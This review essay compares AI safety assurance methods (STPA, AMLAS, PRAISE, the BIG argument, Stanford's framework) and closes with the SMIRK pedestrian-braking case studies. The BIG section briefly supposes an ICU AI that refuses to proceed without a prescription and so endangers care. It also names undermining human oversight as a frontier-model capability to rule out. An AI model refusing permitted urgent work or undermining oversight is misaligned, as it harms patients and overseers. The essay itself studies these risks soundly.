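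STPA depends heavily on the people who use it. Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of the clinical diagram to keep it simple, although a nurse may well be the first person to hear an alarm. They acknowledge that analysts choose what to include, and that describing everything as control and feedback captures shared decisions and social influence poorly. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results. They also carried out the three case studies themselves, so the studies show that STPA can be applied to AI but not how well other teams would apply it. But Bloomfield and Rushby report that another group applied STPA to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

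### AMLAS: an argument in six stages

A hazard analysis produces safety requirements, and someone then has to show that the finished system meets them. Testing alone is rarely enough when the requirements are strict. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual standard for the most critical computer systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. Engineers would need about three billion representative tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this standard. They therefore need an argument that also draws on how the system was designed and built.

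*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for constructing such an argument for a machine-learning component. Its six stages run alongside development. In each stage, the developers produce specified documents or data and use them to fill in an argument pattern, which is an outline with gaps for the claims and evidence. Two of the three engineers behind the 4+1 principles, Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli, also helped to write AMLAS, which suggests that they did not regard their list as a substitute for a framework.

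| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets those requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are valid | The model meets the requirements that fall to the component |
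| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal testing and verification | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | A chosen model, a log of decisions and internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Independent verification results and a log | The model meets each of its requirements on inputs it has not seen |
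| 6. Deployment | The model, the system's safety requirements, descriptions of the system and environment, and realistic operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its requirements inside the working system |

The guidance illustrates several of these stages with a pedestrian detector. At the scoping stage, the requirement might be that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. The model receives only pixels and can't use a requirement in that form, so the developers translate it. The model might have to locate a person to within 5 pixels and detect people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. The pose condition covers cases like the crouching child whom the self-parking car's developers overlooked. Once the condition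 is written down, developers must produce evidence in the later stages that the model meets it.

At the data stage, developers translate the same requirements into requirements for the data, then check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In a road sign example, the guidance combines 43 types of sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Few data sets would cover them all. The developers might find that they have no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They must then either collect one or explain why the gap does not matter.

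At the learning stage, the developers build several candidate models, test them and choose one. They never see the verification data, which other people have assembled to make the model fail. If they could, they might train the model to handle those examples without fixing the general weakness. The verifiers can also use mathematical proof, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof may have little relevance to the real world. For example, a proof that the detector's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 does not show how the detector performs in the rain.

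At deployment, developers have to deal with the model's remaining errors. The guidance describes a car whose detector is right about 80% of the time on a single image, and which uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If errors in five images were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive images of the same crouching child are very similar, and a model that misses the child in one will probably miss the child in the next. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence about how errors cluster. AMLAS at least gives the assessor an opportunity to ask, because it requires developers to justify how they predicted the model's errors and show that the system responds to them safely.

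The main advantage of a structured framework over a list is that developers have to explain how their evidence supports their safety claims. With ALTAI, developers might be able to truthfully answer yes when asked whether they tested for accuracy. Under AMLAS, they have to state which requirement the test supports, which data they used, who withheld those data from them, and what they assumed about the lighting. A critic can then accept most of the argument and dispute a single step. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

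The argument also includes explicit assumptions, above all that the requirements from the system's hazard analysis are correct. If the hazard analysts never thought of wheelchair users, the developers could complete all six stages and still deliver a dangerous detector. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody should use it without other safety standards. Developers need to analyze the system's hazards first, with a method like STPA, and then fit the AMLAS argument into a safety case for the whole system.

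High assurance has traditionally depended on engineers understanding almost completely how a system works inside, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning. They would rather trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that detect its mistakes and limit the consequences. But they admit that these surrounding systems sometimes need AI too. For example, a device that stops a car from hitting pedestrians must itself recognise pedestrians. For a detector like the one in the guidance, engineers probably need both good evidence about the model and a design that does not depend on the model being right every time.

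### Templates for systems that keep changing

AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before putting them to use. Lee and colleagues argue that generative AI, and AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, break several assumptions behind the traditional safety case. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Some tasks have no agreed correct answer to test against. The organisation that uses a model also may not control it. For example, a hospital could finish a safety case for a system built on another company's language model, and the company could then update the model without telling the hospital.

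Their answer is a library of parts, so that developers need not invent a new argument for every system. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and allow the types to overlap. A template is a blueprint for a whole safety case, showing how claims, arguments and evidence fit together. A pattern is a smaller piece of reasoning for a problem that keeps recurring. There are four patterns, which deal with:

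- abilities that evaluators discover only through testing
- risk compared with an existing practice, where no correct answer is available
- systems that change after approval
- decisions that depend on whether a risk has crossed a threshold

The comparative pattern shows both the appeal and the danger of this approach. It lets a developer argue that an AI system is no worse than current practice, which is useful when doctors disagree about the right diagnosis for some scans and the developer cannot report a simple accuracy score. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the existing systems in such comparisons have often never been formally certified. Unless the assessor also asks whether current practice is acceptable, a hospital with a poor record could use its own failings to justify a poor AI system.

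Templates should make safety cases easier to write and compare. The proposal also includes a validator, which assurance bodies would use to check submitted cases, and a registry to store the approved ones. There is still little evidence that the templates work in safety-critical settings. The real system in Lee and colleagues' case study helps a government evaluate tenders, where mistakes could be costly and unfair but are unlikely to kill anyone.

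### A framework for control rooms

STPA and AMLAS are procedures. A conceptual framework is looser. It describes what a good system contains and how the parts should work together, and designers or assessors compare a real system with that description. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) presents one for power grids, railways and air traffic control, where AI systems increasingly advise the people who run the network.

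It describes a system from three views. The operational view covers everything outside the system that affects it, such as operators, supervisors, regulators, simulators and physical conditions. The functional view covers what the system must do to achieve its objectives. The authors count eight core functions, although their description names nine activities, two of which overlap (communicating with the operator and collecting the operator's feedback). The system should:

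- work out the current situation from live and simulated data
- anticipate future events
- communicate with the operator and collect feedback on its help
- select a suitable way for the human and the AI to work together
- learn from the operator's actions
- assist with the decision
- check compliance with regulations
- monitor the AI's behaviour for anomalies

The logical view shows how these functions fit together. The human and the AI both receive information about the network and exchange it through an interface. The AI is monitored throughout, and a regulatory officer checks the final decision against agreed measures of trustworthiness.

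The framework allows for three modes of interaction. In *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers and organises information and may suggest options, but only the operator acts. In *joint human-AI decision-making*, both can observe, decide and act independently, so each needs to know what the other is doing. In *full AI-based control*, the AI carries out simple tasks by itself and the operator directs which tasks it performs. The operator must be able to take back detailed control if something goes wrong. The choice of mode matters for safety because each has its own hazards. In joint decision-making, for example, the operator and the AI can work against each other if they act at once.

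Leyli-abadi and colleagues applied the framework to GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach the control room of an electricity transmission operator. The tool deals with congestion, the overloading of power lines, which can start a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans, showing the advantages and disadvantages of each. The comparison exposed several gaps.

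| Area | What GridOptions offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the model | Plans that trade grid security against simplicity in different ways | Measures of uncertainty, robustness and reliability |
| Support for operators | Help with choosing a plan | Direct support for learning, appropriate trust and motivation |
| Interaction | AI-assisted full human control | More advanced modes, and ways for the AI and the operator to learn from each other |
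| Scope | A standalone tool with a simple interface | A larger area, more kinds of action, other time horizons and links to other control-room tools |
| Trustworthiness | Attention to the developing EU AI Act | A comprehensive risk assessment |

The gaps are not equally serious. Without a measure of uncertainty, an operator cannot tell a plan that depends on an unreliable wind forecast from one that would work in almost any weather. The lack of support for learning could matter if the tool fails and operators have to manage congestion without it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, which would give them practice. The lack of more advanced modes is hardly a fault, because the researchers want evidence that the tool is reliable before anyone gives it more control. The most surprising gap is the risk assessment. They call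 it a fundamental first step, yet it was still to be done when the tool was already in use.

The exercise is weak evidence that the framework finds problems a list would miss. The framework's own authors applied it, with no comparison group. One of them, Jan Viebahn, was also the lead author of the paper that introduced GridOptions. The developers had deliberately limited the first version to release it quickly, so they may already have known about many of the gaps. A list might also have exposed some of them. ALTAI, for example, includes a question about whether an organisation has a procedure for handling low-confidence results, and answering it would soon draw attention to the missing measure of uncertainty.

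The critical-infrastructure framework also gives assessors little help deciding which gaps should block approval. Schiff and colleagues propose six criteria for a useful framework: it should be broad, flexible, iterative, open to the people it affects, specific enough to assign actions to named parties, and documented well enough for someone of moderate skill to apply. The critical-infrastructure framework is broad and flexible, but it has no equivalent of STPA's prompts or AMLAS's required evidence. Stroeve and colleagues go somewhat further in aviation, with a seven-step cycle in which assessors rate a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, from safety to liability, and weigh the trade-offs. They illustrate it with an AI system that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft, but their findings are qualitative because no comparable system is in live operation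 yet.

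## The case for building a framework out of principles

People who would combine the two approaches use principles to set the goals and a structured argument to show whether a particular system meets them. New lists of principles keep appearing without such an argument. The Dumfries House Principles, for example, came out on 4 December 2026, after King Charles had brought AI leaders together in Scotland. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that these principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and that John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to turn them into practice.

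### PRAISE: turning principles into claims

Porter and colleagues at the University of York developed PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance) to build a framework out of principles. It borrows the form of a safety case, but its top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose, in a stated context, will be ethically acceptable. This claim covers more than safety, since avoiding harm is one ethical concern among several.

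Deploying a system is "ethically acceptable" here if none of the people affected could reasonably reject the decision. An objection is reasonable if a person would still have grounds for it while looking for an outcome that everyone else could accept too. The idea comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, and this version is T. M. Scanlon's.

The four principles of medical ethics, adapted to AI, each become a claim that supports the top one:

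- **Beneficence:** the people affected benefit from the system's use.
- **Non-maleficence:** its use does not cause them unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** its use does not unduly limit their capacity to live by their own reasons.
- **Justice:** the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy fall fairly across everyone affected.

Transparency has a supporting role, an arrangement similar to the 4+1 principles of software safety. It covers how the AI works and how people made decisions about it, which assessors need to know to check the other four claims. Porter and colleagues do not give it equal status because openness is not always good. For instance, a developer can bury an awkward fact in a mass of detail or publish something that helps an attacker.

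The paper's example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The developers begin by listing the groups that the service affects. For each benefit to each group, they must show what kind of benefit it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to that group. They must also show that someone will monitor it for as long as the service runs. They do the same for each risk, but show how severe it is instead of how much it matters. If they say that residents will breathe cleaner air, they need evidence beforehand and measurements afterwards. The paper quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

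The autonomy claim covers only people close to the system. The developers consider whether the system deceives these people or pushes them into behaviour they would not otherwise choose, and whether these people can give informed consent and physically stop the system. The developers also consider whether it responds to what these people care about. For example, a lone passenger at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party.

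The developers record their findings in three tables, or matrices, for benefits, risks and autonomy. A simplified version that combines all three might look like this:

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Little say over the car's choices |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer vehicles, cleaner air | Injury, cameras that film them, a detector that works less well for some groups | No real chance to consent |
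| Human taxi drivers | None without compensation | Loss of work | No real chance to consent |
| Workers who build and run the service | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain | Depends on their working conditions |
| Developer and operator | Income | Financial, legal and reputational damage | Outside this part of the argument |
| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | Not specified | Outside this part of the argument |

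### How PRAISE handles trade-offs

The justice claim comes directly below the top claim because the developers have to consider all three matrices together at that point. They do this in three steps.

1. **They remove unfair combinations of roles.** No group may bear only risks. A group that bears risks for a minimal benefit must receive compensation, and nobody who bears risks may have their autonomy unduly limited. The taxi drivers in the table fail this test until someone offers them retraining or other work.
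2. **They check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.** Most passengers might gain from the service while disabled people cannot use it, or poorer residents might have to go further to find affordable transport.
3. **A mixed team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss what is left.** They use reflective equilibrium as a group, taking practical facts into account as well, and propose changes until everyone can endorse the result.

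For the robo-taxi, agreement might depend on the council publishing air-quality data and reviewing the service if pollution exceeds an agreed threshold. The operator might also have to guarantee passengers' privacy. Porter and colleagues recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, attend the discussion to stop the richest or most powerful parties from dominating it. If the developers cannot remove an unfair combination of roles, the working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system as described.

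PRAISE partly answers critics such as Munn, who calls AI principles meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. It defines its terms, at least in outline, and leaves a place under non-maleficence for engineering work such as an AMLAS argument. It does less to answer the charge that principles are toothless, because it has no means of enforcement, though Porter and colleagues expect companies to find ethics harder to ignore as regulators adopt frameworks based on principles.

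### The BIG argument: joining ethics to engineering

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places PRAISE above the technical arguments that engineers already make. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A *balanced* argument considers safety together with other values, such as privacy and fairness, and justifies any trade-offs. An *integrated* argument connects its ethical, social and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to another. A *grounded* argument follows established safety practice, in which engineers start from hazards, consider the context and match their effort to the risk.

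The argument has four layers, each with its own claim.

| Layer | Main claim | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The system's use is ethically acceptable | PRAISE |
| Whole system | The system is sufficiently safe, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions | SACE, a York method for autonomous systems in complex environments |
| Model with a specific purpose | The model meets the safety requirements that fall to it | AMLAS |
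| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Early templates, with no settled method |

A satellite that detects wildfires illustrates the system layer. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control this hazard, engineers require the system to locate a fire to within 200 metres, alert the services within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area. Another hazard is sending firefighters to the wrong place, so the system must not raise more false alarms than the existing service's average of 52 a month. The system layer also covers how people work. In intensive care, nurses sometimes have to give a drug in an emergency before a doctor has written the prescription. An AI system that followed the official procedure and refused to proceed without a prescription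 could make care more dangerous.

An example from sepsis treatment shows how an ethical duty can lead to a change in a model's training. The model recommends doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and a sudden change in dose can seriously harm the patient. When engineers tested it on past cases, it recommended a large change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The engineers gave the model information about relative changes in dose and added a penalty to the formula it minimises during training:

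penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for dose changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute and grows in proportion to any excess. The engineers choose λ, the weight given to the excess. After they retrained the model, it recommended large changes in only 8% of cases. A critic can trace the reasoning from the duty not to harm patients, to the hazard of a sudden change in dose, to the penalty term in the formula and the test result.

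General-purpose models fit less easily, because their developers rarely specify a context of use. Safety cases for frontier models have mostly concerned large-scale dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Habli and colleagues adapt an earlier proposal for these cases. For each capability, developers argue either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The controls might include the model's own trustworthy behaviour or oversight by other, credible AI systems. Developers also have to define "unacceptable" and "credible".

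In the BIG argument, a frontier safety case is one part of a larger case for a particular use. Suppose a hospital wants a tool that writes discharge letters with a general-purpose language model. Evidence from the model's developer that it cannot help make weapons does not show that the letters will mention a patient's allergies. The hospital would still need arguments about the tool, the staff who check the letters and the patients who rely on them. But some capabilities, such as undermining human oversight, are a concern in any context. Habli and colleagues want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not display these capabilities, and to assess its safety once they know how people will use it.

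This is a convincing account of how the pieces should fit together, but there is little evidence that teams can build the whole framework. The paper illustrates different layers with different systems and never follows a single system through all of them. It acknowledges that safety cases in general lack robust evidence of effectiveness, and says the field urgently needs case studies of real AI systems.

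### A list that grew into a framework

A list can also become a framework gradually. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles* (2023) began as 37 principles with short definitions. They range from safety and privacy to "wherewithal", meaning the developer has enough money to keep the product going. *Core Principles* defines these terms to make them more precise, on the view that vague terms were weakening the laws and standards that relied on them.

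Definitions turned out not to be enough. Stanford Law School's *From List to Restatement-Like Framework* (2026) describes the original definition of privacy as accurate but inert. It said that AI systems should respect personal data in line with the law and society's expectations, which gives an engineer nothing specific to do on a given day. The framework has been gaining structure since then, and the paper compares the result to a restatement, a legal work that organises court decisions into clear rules with comments and examples.

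| Addition | What it contains | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards | 47 standards, as of August 2026, linked to the principles they support | An auditor can trace a requirement to a recognised authority |
| Life-cycle phases | Ten phases, from first design to retirement, with owners, evidence and measures for each | An engineer can see when to act, and a regulator what evidence to request |
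| Controls | 48 practical measures, each linked to at least one principle | A developer can explain the purpose of each measure |
| Risks | 18 risks, rated for severity and likelihood | A risk officer can start from a risk and find the relevant principles and standards |
| Operative standards with comments (in progress) | What each principle requires and what it does not | A developer can tell what would count as compliance |
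| Commentary (in progress) | Developments in law and research, including open questions | A lawyer can see which points are still unsettled |

The life-cycle phases probably make the most practical difference. Stanford Law School's *Turning AI Governance Into Operational Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of "monitor for bias". The framework turns this into an instruction to measure how differently the system treats groups during evaluation, and then to count the alerts each month that show its behaviour drifting. The links between the framework's parts also make gaps visible. In April 2026, when there were over 500 links, eight of the 37 principles had no published standard behind them.

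The Stanford framework covers AI governance in general and lacks the central feature of PRAISE, which is an argument that a particular system is acceptable. A company could link "safety" to a respected standard and name an owner for every phase without showing that its AI scan reader is safe in a given hospital.

### Does the structure resolve conflicts?

A bare list of principles does not help assessors when two of them conflict. The Stanford links do not help much either, because they connect each principle to its supporting standards and controls but do not show how to weigh one principle against another. PRAISE should help more, since its justice claim exists largely to deal with trade-offs.

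The first real test of PRAISE was on Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, applied PRAISE in four workshops. The team included staff from Ufonia, Dora's maker. Dora's benefits were substantial. In one review of 742 patients who completed a call, 60% no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

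The workshops drew attention to risks to clinicians, which had received less consideration than risks to patients. If Dora handles routine calls, clinicians may see only difficult cases and burn out faster, and trainees may lose a chance to practise. Hospitals usually decide to use Dora without asking individual clinicians for consent, yet clinicians may take the blame if something goes wrong.

The team also found a direct conflict between autonomy and benefit. Clinicians can intervene before the calls begin but have much less chance once they start. Letting clinicians step into any call would restore some control, but Dora could then no longer phone all 80 patients on a clinic's list at once, which is much of the point of automating the calls.

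The team proposed that patients could choose a call from a human or have a number to ring with concerns. Hospitals could also clarify who is responsible for mistakes and give clinicians more support and training. These changes would ease some of the conflicts but do not settle how much control clinicians should have over the calls. A bare list of principles would have led to these proposals less directly.

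Kaas and colleagues found no clearly unfair combination of roles, but this finding is weak because it assumes that the limits on autonomy were not "undue", which was the question in dispute. They left the definition of "undue" to later work, along with the problem of incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for comparing things like a patient's health and a clinician's professional freedom. The results were interim, and the team still planned to involve patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators. Without them, the workshops could not test whether the affected groups would agree.

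PRAISE does resolve some conflicts. It forbids making a group bear risks without benefits, so it would block a robo-taxi service that saved thousands of passengers time but harmed taxi drivers without compensating them, however large the total benefit. It also allows only "tolerable" risks into the final discussion, so developers cannot use convenience to justify an intolerable risk of death. This should partly reassure engineers who worry that treating safety as one value among several will weaken it. But assessors still have to decide what is tolerable, and Porter and colleagues say that thresholds for harms such as distress or loss of privacy remain an open question.

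PRAISE relies on discussion to resolve the conflicts that remain. It answers the charge that the method lacks a standard of impartiality better than the original medical principles do, because it adopts Scanlon's test of whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the outcome. However, a real meeting can depart from that standard if a powerful company holds out for better terms or a group with few alternatives accepts a bad deal. Agreement is therefore evidence, but not proof, that nobody could reasonably object. Porter and colleagues also don't explain what should happen if the parties never agree.

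More technical methods have the same limit. Habli and colleagues describe a robot that helps people with restricted movement to dress at home and can also control the curtains. If a half-dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, respect for autonomy favours obeying, but privacy and dignity count against it. Engineers can write these norms as precise rules in a formal language, which should make the conflict easier to find, but someone still has to decide whether the robot should obey, refuse or ask again. Choosing λ in the sepsis model involves a similar judgement, because a higher value discourages sudden changes in dose, including those a patient needs.

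Recording a conflict between principles is useful even when the framework can't resolve it. If a hospital writes down that it gave clinicians less control in return for faster follow-up, clinicians can challenge the decision and managers can revisit it when new evidence arrives. With only a list of principles, the hospital could tick both "human oversight" and "benefit to patients" without mentioning that it had reduced one to gain the other.

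### Does the result stay simple?

The top level of PRAISE is as easy to read as any list, and a patient representative could use it to follow the discussion, but the method is harder to apply. If the robo-taxi's developers find just two benefits and two risks for each of the six groups, they have 24 items. Each item needs four supporting points, such as its likelihood and a plan to monitor it, so they have 96 points to establish before they reach autonomy or justice. Kaas and colleagues found the method "challenging to apply", even though three of them had helped to devise it. The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page names only one evaluation, the Dora study, so it is unclear how a hospital without expert help would cope.

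The developers also have to decide which groups count as affected. Porter and colleagues ask whether these should include the people who mine the minerals for the hardware, those who label the training images, and future generations. Including too many groups could make the assessment impossible to finish, but a narrow scope may exclude people who suffer serious harm.

The Stanford framework has become more demanding too. Its author checks every addition by hand against primary sources, sometimes updating the framework daily, and remarks that a restatement, unlike a list, cannot be written in an afternoon. Stanford Law School suggests that a small team could use the 48 controls as a lightweight checklist. That would keep much of the simplicity, but the checklist would be longer than the original list of 37 principles, and the team would still have no argument that its system is safe.

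## Which approach finds more of what can go wrong

To compare how much a list and a framework find, assessors have to apply both to the same system. A Swedish research project nearly did this with SMIRK, a driver-assistance system that brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Researchers assessed the planned system with ALTAI in 2021 and completed an AMLAS safety case for the version they built in 2022.

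### ALTAI and the planned system

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) examined how well ALTAI suits this kind of product. They invented a supplier, Company X, that was developing SMIRK for a carmaker in four planned versions. The simplest would handle one pedestrian on a straight road in perfect conditions. The most advanced would handle bends, bad weather and several pedestrians, and would retrain its neural network in each car every night. Two students drafted the ALTAI answers, two researchers refined them with ethics in mind, and four people from an engineering company then checked them.

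| ALTAI requirement | What they applied | What they set aside | What needs the carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Over-reliance, interference with the driver, training for overseers | Questions about systems that deal directly with users, including emotional attachment | Showing the driver when SMIRK is ready to act |
| Technical robustness and safety | Everything | Nothing | Security of the car's network |
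| Privacy and data governance | Everything, except for the simplest version, which learns only from synthetic images | Nothing | A way for users to report privacy problems |
| Transparency | Tracing and explaining decisions, for example after an accident | Communication with users | Explaining the system to customers |
| Fairness | Bias in the training data, consulting affected groups | Accessibility | An interface that suits drivers with disabilities |
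| Society and environment | Nothing | Everything | Too broad for one supplier to address |
| Accountability | Outside audits, risk management | Redress, because the driver stays responsible | Nothing specific |

The exercise raised several problems that a test of the pedestrian detector would miss. Drivers might rely on SMIRK in conditions it cannot handle, and might be confused when the car suddenly brakes. Engineers can learn about missed pedestrians from the car's logs, which will show that the driver braked or the car hit someone. Unnecessary braking is harder to identify afterwards, so drivers need a button or a voice command to report it. Street images also raise privacy concerns because they contain faces, and people's clothes or the buildings behind them can reveal their politics or religion.

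Borg and colleagues took the main hazard from a separate hazard workshop, though, not from ALTAI. Participants there concluded that braking for something other than a pedestrian was a bigger worry than missing one. Many of the answers to ALTAI's questions were plans to follow an existing standard. Borg and colleagues thought that certification under two automotive safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, would deal with most of the general safety questions. That is sensible, but it means much of the coverage would come from the standards rather than from ALTAI.

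ALTAI includes a good question about tested fall-back plans but no standard for judging the answer, and the answer for SMIRK is weak. If SMIRK classifies the camera input as unreliable, it prompts the driver to take over. But it consults the camera only when a collision is less than four seconds away, which leaves the driver very little time.

The decision to set aside the whole requirement on society and the environment is also debatable. Borg and colleagues argued that a driver-assistance system has only marginal, indirect effects of this kind. This is reasonable for the simplest version but less convincing for a fleet of cars that each retrain a neural network overnight, because ALTAI's environmental questions cover energy use. Users can narrow even a broad list by deciding that a question does not apply to them.

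They made three recommendations for a revised ALTAI:

- It should have variants for different stages of a system's life, because many of the questions seem to assume a finished product.
- Ethicists and engineers should adapt it to particular fields, as they have done with general safety standards. They could begin by adding examples.
- Its sections should be better balanced and overlap less. Technical robustness and safety covers too much, and most of the questions on accountability repeat earlier ones.

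### A safety case for the version they built

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a two-year project that its authors believe was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who had not helped write it. They kept the operating conditions as simple as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The car exists only in a simulator, and the developers warn against putting SMIRK in a real vehicle.

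A radar first detects an object that the car could hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the result before the car brakes. The main part of the cage is an anomaly detector, which compresses the image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK does not brake. The cage also applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground.

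The hazard workshop had identified two hazards:

- **Missed pedestrian:** the car fails to brake. This could easily kill someone, but the driver can still brake.
- **Ghost braking:** the car brakes when it should not. This can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

The main safety requirement covers both failing to brake and braking needlessly, because SMIRK must brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The developers turned this into numerical limits for the detector and requirements about the variety of people it must recognise. A formal review of the first draft led to two more requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance. The requirement on pose covers only upright people, so SMIRK does not have to recognise someone sitting or lying in the road.

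To generate data, the developers put eight simulated figures through 616 scenarios each, for 4,928 in total. They added 100 scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes that should not trigger the brakes. They kept back a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for verification. Engineers from a partner company, who had not helped to develop the model, then tested it on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | Detector with anomaly detector |
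|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the anomaly detector brought them below the limit. But the anomaly detector also rejected images of real pedestrians, causing 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were of the road worker. If the three figures appear about equally often at that distance, SMIRK missed the road worker in roughly 8% to 9% of the images that showed it. That would exceed the 7% limit if the limit applied to each figure separately, but the system passed because the average miss rate across all the images was 3.2%. The paper's log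 of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not road workers.

The last row contains another problem. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, but the testers used a limit of 3%. The result of 2.3% meets their limit but not the requirement. The developers' own review caught neither problem, but outsiders can find both because the safety case sets out its requirements and results in detail.

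Tests of the whole system went better. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes.

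The log of known errors is useful too. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view. The detector was so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

The paper also lists limits to the evidence. Little in the simulated scenes varied except the clouds, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. Deliberate attacks were out of scope. According to the project's page, mirrored on ecosyste.ms, the developers also assumed that the rest of the development met ISO 26262 and did not assess the safety of outside tools.

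### What each assessment found

The two studies come from the same project and cover the same product at different stages. They share three authors, the radar-and-camera design and the idea of a safety cage. The earlier study covered four planned versions, used an older detector (YOLOv3) and aimed for Level 2 on the standard scale of driving automation. By 2022 the developers had built only the simplest version, with a newer detector (YOLOv5) and a target of Level 1. Socha, Borg and Henriksson describe this version in *SMIRK*, and its code and training data are public.

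| Problem | ALTAI, 2021 | AMLAS, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers rely on the system too much | Raised, with a dashboard light as one remedy | Not examined |
| Drivers do not understand why the car braked | Raised | Not examined |
| Attackers interfere with the system | Raised, mostly left to certification | Excluded |
| Cameras record people's faces and surroundings | Raised | Did not arise with synthetic images |
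| Wheelchair users and older people | Named as groups to consult | Missing from the eight figures |
| The car brakes for an object | Taken from the hazard workshop | Measured, and reduced with the anomaly detector |
| The anomaly detector fails within 10 m | Not found | Found, and switched off at that range |
| The anomaly detector rejects real pedestrians | Not found | Visible in the results, but not in the error log |
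| The detector misses partly hidden pedestrians | Not found | Found and measured |
| Someone runs towards the car from close ahead | Not found | Found in a system test |

The ALTAI team looked beyond the detector to the driver, the carmaker and the people on camera, but the AMLAS team learned much more about how the system fails. The clearest example of the difference is wheelchair users, whom Borg and colleagues included because they asked whom the company should consult. The safety case used the human figures in the simulator's catalogue, where all the children were boys and all the road workers were men.

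This comparison is partly unfair to ALTAI, because in 2021 there was no finished system to test, and a team that took ALTAI's questions on accuracy seriously would eventually have run tests as well. It is also unfair to structured frameworks, because AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. A full STPA of the car and its driver would probably have found over-reliance too.

The studies were not independent either. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* cites the ALTAI study as a reason for testing men, women and children separately, and the problem with the road worker was visible only in those separate results. In this project the engineers used the list to decide which groups to look at and the framework to get a result for each group, and they could not have found the problem with only one of the two.

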